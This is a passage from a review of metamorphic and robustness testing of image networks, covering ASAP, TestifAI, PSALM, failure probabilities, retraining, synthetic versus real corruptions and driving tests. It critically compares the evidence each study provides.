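Testing fewer strengths saves time but may miss a narrow range in which accuracy collapses. A year later, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a method called ASAP that concentrates on the strengths where accuracy might cross the threshold:

1. Measure accuracy at the weakest and the strongest setting.
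2. Draw two parabolas through these two points, one curving upwards and one downwards. Assume that the true accuracy curve lies between them.
3. If neither parabola crosses the threshold between the two points, test nothing more in that interval.
4. Otherwise, measure accuracy at the midpoint and repeat the procedure for each half, until the intervals reach a minimum width.

The tester chooses the curvature â of the parabolas. If two tested strengths are a distance w apart, each parabola is furthest from the straight line joining their accuracies at the midpoint, where the gap is âw²/4. Suppose accuracy is 86.5% at every strength from 0 to 1, the threshold Θ is 80% and â is 128. With w = 1/16, a parabola can dip by 12.5 percentage points, which is below the threshold at 74%, so ASAP tests the midpoint. With w = 1/32, it can dip by only 3.1 points, so ASAP stops. It therefore tests 33 strengths,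 the same number as it tested for JPEG compression on the breast cancer network.

The table compares ASAP with a test of 1,024 strengths on the breast cancer network and a digit classifier. The last column shows the estimate from about as many evenly spaced strengths as ASAP used.

| Network and change | Strengths tested by ASAP | Minutes: all 1,024 | Minutes: ASAP | Robustness: all 1,024 | ASAP | Evenly spaced |
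|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, compression | 17 | 2,365 | 39 | 4.59% | 4.49% | 5.56% |
| Digits, blur | 16 | 1,086 | 17 | 0.10% | 0.00% | 6.25% |
| Digits, zoom | 40 | 1,772 | 42 | 65.85% | 67.57% | 65.85% |
| Cancer, noise | 56 | 716 | 39 | 43.80% | 43.26% | 43.86% |
| Cancer, brightness | 49 | 693 | 33 | 57.27% | 57.23% | 57.69% |
| Cancer, blur | 225 | 700 | 154 | 73.66% | 73.05% | 72.66% |

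ASAP cut the search time by 78% to 98%, and its error always stayed below two percentage points. Most of the saving comes from testing fewer strengths. Of the 14 combinations of network and change, ASAP's estimate was closer than the evenly spaced estimate in five, further off in two and equally good in seven. ASAP's advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess in advance how many strengths are enough.

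Arcaini and colleagues also prove that the error can't exceed the total width of the intervals ASAP left unresolved, divided by the width of the whole range. The proof assumes that the true curve lies between the parabolas. For zoom on digits, the curve didn't, and the error was 1.72 percentage points, above the limit of 0.29. Doubling â brought the error down to 0.03. A tester can't check the assumption without measuring the whole curve, so the guarantee depends on choosing a suitable â.

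The assumption is reasonable for accuracy averaged over 1,000 images, which usually changes gradually. It would be poor for a single image, whose predicted label can flip back and forth, as MobileNet's predictions did under brightness changes in Pei and colleagues' tests. ASAP needs correct labels to measure accuracy, but a tester without them could apply the same method to the share of images that keep their predicted label.

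### TestifAI: predicting combined changes

ASAP deals with one change at a time, but in practice an image may be dark, blurred and badly framed at once. Arif and colleagues' tool, TestifAI, uses tests of simpler combinations to estimate how a network performs on combinations like this.

Suppose a tester chooses three changes and gives each a severity from 0 (absent) to 5. There are 6³ = 216 combinations:

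- 1 with no change
- 15 with one change
- 75 with two changes
- 125 with all three

Testing all 216 combinations of changes on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million queries. TestifAI runs only the 91 combinations that apply at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125, which saves 58% of the queries. The saving grows quickly with the number of available changes. With four available, TestifAI runs 171 of 1,296 combinations, and with ten it would run 1,176 of about 60 million.

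If the changes acted independently, prediction would be easy. Suppose the network labels 90% of images correctly under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third. Arif and colleagues would then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. (Strictly, this counts images that the network gets wrong without any change several times over, so it is too low for a network that makes many ordinary errors.)

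Changes often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest on the right and wrong answers from the 91 combinations it ran. The forest is a set of 100 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the severities and then estimates the chance of a correct label.

TestifAI also stops a test early if more images seem unlikely to change the result. It runs the network on batches of 100 images and stops when the score changes by less than 0.005 between batches over a window of three. The score on 100 images is always a multiple of 0.01, so the scores must be identical to meet this threshold. Identical scores are much more likely when the network gets nearly every image right or nearly every image wrong. Early stopping raised the saving to 62% on CIFAR-10, 73% on digits and driving scenes, and 83% on traffic signs.

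More than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, but this figure overstates how well the method predicts because it includes the combinations on which the forest trained. A harder test used the 27 combinations in which all three changes have a severity of at least 3, none of which were in the training data. The forest's average error on these was as high as 10.9 points, depending on the task, whereas the abstract gives an error of less than 7%.

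Large errors are most likely in this region because a decision tree can only return averages of results in its training data, and none of those involved three changes. If a third strong change does much more damage than any two, the forest will probably underestimate the damage. Arif and colleagues recommend running a few three-change tests when a tester suspects such an effect.

They also compared their chosen tests with the same number picked at random from all the combinations, and repeated the experiment ten times. Starting with the simplest combinations gave more accurate predictions. However, they evaluated each forest on the combinations it hadn't trained on, so the two approaches had different test sets.

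### PSALM: sampling in proportion

ASAP and TestifAI reduce the number of changes to test. A tester can also save queries by testing fewer source images, but then the choice of images matters more. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) study this choice for metamorphic testing in general. They divide the possible source inputs into separate parts and draw from each part in proportion to its size. They do the same for metamorphic groups, each made up of source inputs and their follow-up inputs.

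Suppose a collection of street photographs contains 80% day scenes and 20% night scenes, and the tester can afford ten tests. PSALM picks eight day scenes and two night scenes, while random selection might pick no night scenes at all. If the network never fails by day and fails on half of the night scenes, the chance of finding at least one violation is

- 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% with random selection
- 1 − 1⁸ × 0.5² = 75% with PSALM.

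The gain is much smaller when failures are spread more evenly. With failure rates of 1% by day and 11% at night, the chance rises from 26.3% to 26.9%.

Zhou and colleagues prove that PSALM's chance is never lower than that of random selection, however the tester divides the inputs. If part i has a violation rate vᵢ and supplies nᵢ of the n tests, and v is the overall violation rate, then

1 − (1 − v₁)^n₁ · (1 − v₂)^n₂ · … ≥ 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

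The proof assumes that the parts don't overlap, that the tester may draw the same input twice, and that the numbers are exactly proportional. It also shows that choosing source inputs and choosing groups work equally well if the two divisions match and every source input belongs to the same number of groups. Without these conditions, either method can work better.

Exact proportions are often impossible because tests come in whole numbers. PSALM first takes one test from each part, then repeatedly adds a test to the part with the lowest sampling rate. With ten tests and ten parts, each part gets one test, even if one part holds 91% of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues blame rounding for PSALM doing slightly worse than random selection of source inputs on two of the eight programs in their experiments. On two others, PSALM raised the average chance of detecting a planted bug from 6% to 28% and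 from 8% to 26%.

None of the eight programs was an image network. They were ordinary functions, such as an income tax calculator, and for a CNN the guarantee is less valuable. If 12% of follow-up images cause a violation, 37 random tests already have a 99% chance of finding at least one. A tester then cares more about how many violations the tests find, and on average PSALM finds the same number as random selection:

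n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … = nv.

Its main benefit for image testing is that even a small test can't leave out the night scenes by chance. It would matter more for a very reliable network, where even a single violation is noteworthy.

### What would a fair comparison need?

In a fair comparison, each method gets the same number of queries, including those used for rejected candidates, validity checks and learning. If the methods use different generators, researchers must also report the time each method takes, as the CIFAR-10 example shows.

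Testers should compare a guided search with a random search that uses the same transformations and ranges, and they should do so at several budgets. Suppose 1% of random transformations make the network fail on each image. With 500 tries per image, random search would find a failure on 99.3% of images, so even an excellent guided search could hardly do better. With 20 tries, random search would find a failure on only 18%, so a good guided search could do noticeably better.

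Both kinds of search involve chance, so comparing a single run of each proves little. The comparison should also count only failures that are valid and distinct. Suppose two tools each use 10,000 queries. One finds 600 failures, of which 300 are valid and fall into 40 clusters. The other finds 300, of which 270 are valid and fall into 90 clusters. The first tool finds twice as many failures, but only 4 distinct valid ones per 1,000 queries, compared with 9 for the second.

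| Comparison | Equal budget | Random baseline | Repeated runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEvolution's seven algorithms | Yes | No | At least 3 | Errors, with only an automatic validity check |
| HOMRS and random chains | No | Yes | 10 searches, 30 random sets | Source images whose label changes |
| Maryam and colleagues' three generators | Same limit on images, different times | No | No, but up to 99 starting images each | Failures that two people judged |
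| ASAP and other sampling methods | Yes, for evenly spaced strengths | Yes | 100 for random sampling | Error in the estimated robustness |
| TestifAI and random tests | Yes | Yes | 10 | Error in the predicted accuracy |
| PSALM and random selection | Yes | Yes | 30 | Chance of finding a planted bug |

None of these comparisons meets all the conditions. The three with equal budgets, random baselines and repeated runs don't count failing images. Maryam and colleagues have the best evidence on validity, but without a random baseline we can't tell how much their genetic algorithm contributes. Adding one would mean generating the same number of images by random steps from the same starting codes. This would be quick for the faster generators, taking about a second per starting image for the GAN on CIFAR-10.

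## Do the failures found matter outside the test?

Researchers usually want more from a test than a list of failing images. They may treat the number of failures as a measure of robustness, retrain the network on the failing images, or infer from failures in synthetic fog that the network would also fail in real fog. Each of these steps needs evidence that the test doesn't provide.

### Failure counts and failure probabilities

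Suppose a network reads a car's camera, and its failure rate depends on the weather. The figures in the table are invented.

| Condition | Share of images in use | Failure rate | Failures as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Light fog | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Dense fog | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

The network fails on 2.7% of the images it receives in use. But a search that rewards failures will soon concentrate on dense fog, where 1,000 queries produce about 600 failures. A weaker search would find fewer failures in the same network, so the number found depends partly on how effective the search is.

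To get a probability, the tester must draw the follow-up images at random from a stated distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the robustness of a network f around a source image x as

PR(x) = P(f(x′) = f(x)),

where x′ is a randomly changed copy of x. The distribution should reflect how often each change occurs in use. Averaging PR(x) over the source images, weighted by how often each kind occurs, gives a figure for the whole network. Software engineers call these weights the operational profile.

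As with the violation rate, a network that gives every image the same label would have a perfect score. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore count wrong labels instead of changed ones. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that each has only one correct label, and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + …,

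where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network mislabels. The weather table does the same calculation with three large cells. Their demonstration uses points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. The same grid for a 28 × 28 digit would have 250⁷⁸⁴ cells, so the exact method can't work on images without drastic simplification. It also assumes that the available data are a random sample of what the network will meet, but developers often collect equal numbers of each class.

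Even with random sampling, finding no failures gives only a limited guarantee. If n independent tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. That bound is 0.3% after 1,000 tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million tests. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare failures, used a million random changes per MNIST image to obtain reference values. The 3/n bound doesn't apply after a directed search, because each candidate depends on earlier results and the search may have settled where the network works well. Only an exhaustive test like VeriVis's can rule out failures, and it does so for just one image and one range of changes.

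Subset simulation, an older method that *SCARCE* uses for comparison, needs far fewer queries. It keeps the 10% of random changes that bring the network closest to an error, samples more changes that are at least as close, keeps the closest 10% of those, and repeats. After six rounds, the remaining changes make up one millionth (0.1⁶) of the original distribution. Although the search is directed, it can produce a probability because it tracks how rare each step is. It can still miss a small group of failures if no early sample comes near them. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate methods may overlook critical failures and so overestimate robustness, and proposes exact statistical tests instead.

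Researchers disagree about how much rare failures should matter. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that searches which ignore the operational profile may waste effort on failures that almost never occur. Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, objects that estimating the likelihood of errors discourages developers from looking for corner cases. Both points apply to the invented network. Dense fog causes less than a quarter of its failures, but a developer would still want to know that the network fails on 60% of images with dense fog.

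### Does retraining help with other kinds of change?

*CAGFuzz* (2019) is typical of the early evidence for retraining. Adding the images it generated to the training data of LeNet, VGG and ResNet-20 networks raised their accuracy on validation images. By contrast, *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes how each added batch of adversarial examples lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which limits how many a developer can add.

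Many of the largest gains from retraining are on images that resemble the retraining images. Vekariya and colleagues report an average gain of 77.53 percentage points for FuzzInsight on such images, and DILLEMA's gain was also on its own images. SegRMT's gains, however, partly carried over to gradient attacks.

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) also tested their networks on kinds of change left out of the retraining. They trained YOLOv3, a CNN object detector, to find people in 10,000 photographs of crowds, and searched for failures in another 5,000. One group of runs used natural changes, such as brightness, sharpness, flips and scaling. The other used Daedalus, an adversarial attack that makes a detector report many false boxes. An image counted as a failure if the detector's average precision, a score lowered by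 both missed people and false boxes, fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter version).

The team retrained the detector on the 10,000 photographs plus the failures. The table shows average precision on three versions of the test images. The last two columns contain the original scores adjusted by the paper's relative gains.

| Test images | Before retraining | Retrained on natural changes | Retrained on adversarial changes |
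|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Corrupted (noise, blur, weather) | 25.3% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial | 28.7% | 46.2% | 47.2% |

The gains extend to other kinds of change. Networks retrained on adversarial images improved on corrupted images almost as much as networks retrained on natural changes. But the similarity is suspicious, because the two treatments are so different and the effects were nearly the same even on unaltered photographs. The failures came from photographs outside the original training set, so both groups also trained on more photographs of crowds. Retraining on the same extra photographs, unaltered, would show how much they contributed.

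Better detection in general can't explain everything, though, because precision on adversarial images rose relative to precision on unaltered ones, from 66% of it before retraining to 84% after retraining on natural changes. For corrupted images, the ratio rose only from 58% to 63%.

Some runs accepted a failure only if it also raised neuron coverage or a related measure, but this requirement didn't help. After retraining on natural changes, the average relative gain on corrupted images was 36.7% with the requirement and 39.3% without it. Only two networks in each group were retrained without it, so the small difference may be due to chance.

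Pavlitskaya and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary augmentation, which would apply the same changes at random without checking whether they cause failures. The experiment therefore can't show that searching for failures was worth the effort.

*Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models* (Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2023) makes a comparison of this kind. Its test, like MetaOD, pastes an extra object into a photograph. It moves the pasted object step by step towards the pixels that matter most for detecting an existing object, and counts a failure if the detector loses the existing object, changes its class or shifts its box. The detector, a version of YOLO, uses dropout to estimate its own uncertainty, as HOMRS does.

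The team retrained the detector on photographs with one to five objects pasted in, either where pasting had caused failures or at random. Before retraining, 14.2% of the tests failed. "Worse" is the share of existing objects that failed more often after retraining.

| Pasted objects | Random places: failure rate | Worse | Failure places: failure rate | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 39.3% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
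| 2 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 12.5% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 38.3% | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 36.4% | 11.4% | 32.4% |

Random pasting is a form of ordinary augmentation, so this is fairly good evidence that the location of the failures is useful information. With one or two pasted objects the advantage is tiny, but with three or more it is about four or five percentage points. Even in the best case, retraining made the detector less reliable on about a quarter of the objects.

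Uncertainty also fell, from 2.31 to 2.03 in the setting with the fewest failures. Wang and colleagues treat this as another sign of robustness, but their first experiment casts doubt on that. When the detector's scores were similar, objects with low uncertainty failed more often than those with high uncertainty.

They repeated the test only with pasted objects, so the gain may not extend to blur, fog or other changes. The detector might have learned to ignore the unnatural edges of pasted objects, which would not help on a real street.

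### Do synthetic failures match real ones?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks on synthetic changes and on unaltered photographs from other collections. A more accurate network tends to do better on both, so they first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is

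ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test images, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, and β gives the value of acc₂ that is typical for a network with that acc₁. If networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 68% on the new photographs, one that scores 70% has an effective robustness of two points.

One of the new collections was ImageNetV2, which researchers made by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test set. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual changes, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors, but training with them didn't make networks much more robust to the new photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to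 Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

But the photographs in ImageNetV2 aren't especially foggy or blurred, so this result doesn't show that synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real corruptions more directly. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes street scenes and tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The table shows how well the synthetic scores predicted the real ones.

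| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers needn't photograph bad weather. The weak result for brightness is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. But synthetic fog is one of the most common changes in this field, and it predicted real fog less well than synthetic frost did. They also didn't adjust for ordinary accuracy, so part of the 0.759 may only reflect that better networks are better at everything.

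The correlations compare whole networks, so two networks could keep the same ranking in synthetic and real snow even if each missed different cars in the two kinds of snow. ACDC includes clear photographs of roughly the same places as its foggy ones, so a researcher could add synthetic fog to a clear photograph and check whether the network makes the same mistakes in the real fog.

### From a wrong steering angle to a car off the road

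A wrong steering angle on one image may have no effect on a drive if the network corrects it on the next, but many small errors in the same direction can take the car off the road. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2021), the average error on separate images is therefore a poor guide to driving. In 2020, Haq and colleagues used a simulator to compare tests on separate images with tests of whole drives for two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. In many drives, the car left its lane even though the average steering error was acceptable.

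Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected the averaging was to blame. If a car drives well for a minute and badly for three seconds, the average steering error over the whole drive is still low. They repeated the experiment with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated copy of it. For each failed drive, they measured the steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the road. The car's route differed from any a person had driven, so they took the correct angle for each image from the most similar image in the training set.

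| Drives | Simulator: Autumn | Simulator: Chauffeur | Real car: Autumn | Real car: Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road, large steering error | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Stayed on the road, small steering error | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The two kinds of test agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the real car. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole drive, as Haq's team had done, the image-level test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures in the simulator and 9 of Chauffeur's. This is strong evidence that averaging hid many errors.

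The experiment by Stocco and colleagues is much weaker evidence that an image-level violation leads to a driving failure. They started from the moment the car left the road and looked back for errors, but a tester who finds a violation needs to know what happens next. Every failed drive also used corrupted images and every safe drive used clean ones, so a check that only detected corruption would have matched the outcomes perfectly. To show how often a large error is harmless, the experiment would need drives in which the images were corrupted but the car stayed on the road.

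The nine false alarms on the real car show that a reported failure can be harmless. In the cases that Stocco and colleagues examined, the network steered differently from the human driver, for example by turning earlier into a bend, but still safely. On a full-sized car, the result would also depend on other sensors, backup systems and the driver. Zhao therefore argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that figures for the network alone can mislead.

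### Small networks and current vision models

Many of the experiments on search and coverage used LeNet, VGG or small ResNets, trained on a few tens of thousands of images. Current vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and bad weather. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard corruptions in ImageNet-C are therefore familiar to such models, and shows that scores on them have levelled off. A LeNet's failure rate on foggy images is probably a very poor guide to how often a current model would fail on them.

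The team then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also process text. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied far more between models, so altered images can still expose large differences between modern networks.

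But the distortions are deliberately artificial, and the team set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than chance. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. A model's mistake isn't a valid failure if people can't recognise the object either.

Much milder changes can also affect large models. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* used 30 underwater photographs that BLIP, a captioning model, had classified correctly. Combinations of changes such as rotations of up to 5 degrees and sideways shifts of up to 3% altered the output of BLIP and of CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The test was strict, however. It treated a change of one in BLIP's count of fish as a violation, although zooming in can push a fish out of the picture.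 For CLIP, the lowest threshold was a 1% change in confidence.

The metamorphic relations are easy to apply to other models because they need only an input and an output, but the failure rates don't transfer and quickly go out of date. CLIP dates from 2021, BLIP from 2022, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, so even the tests published in 2025 and 2026 give little idea of how often the newest models fail.
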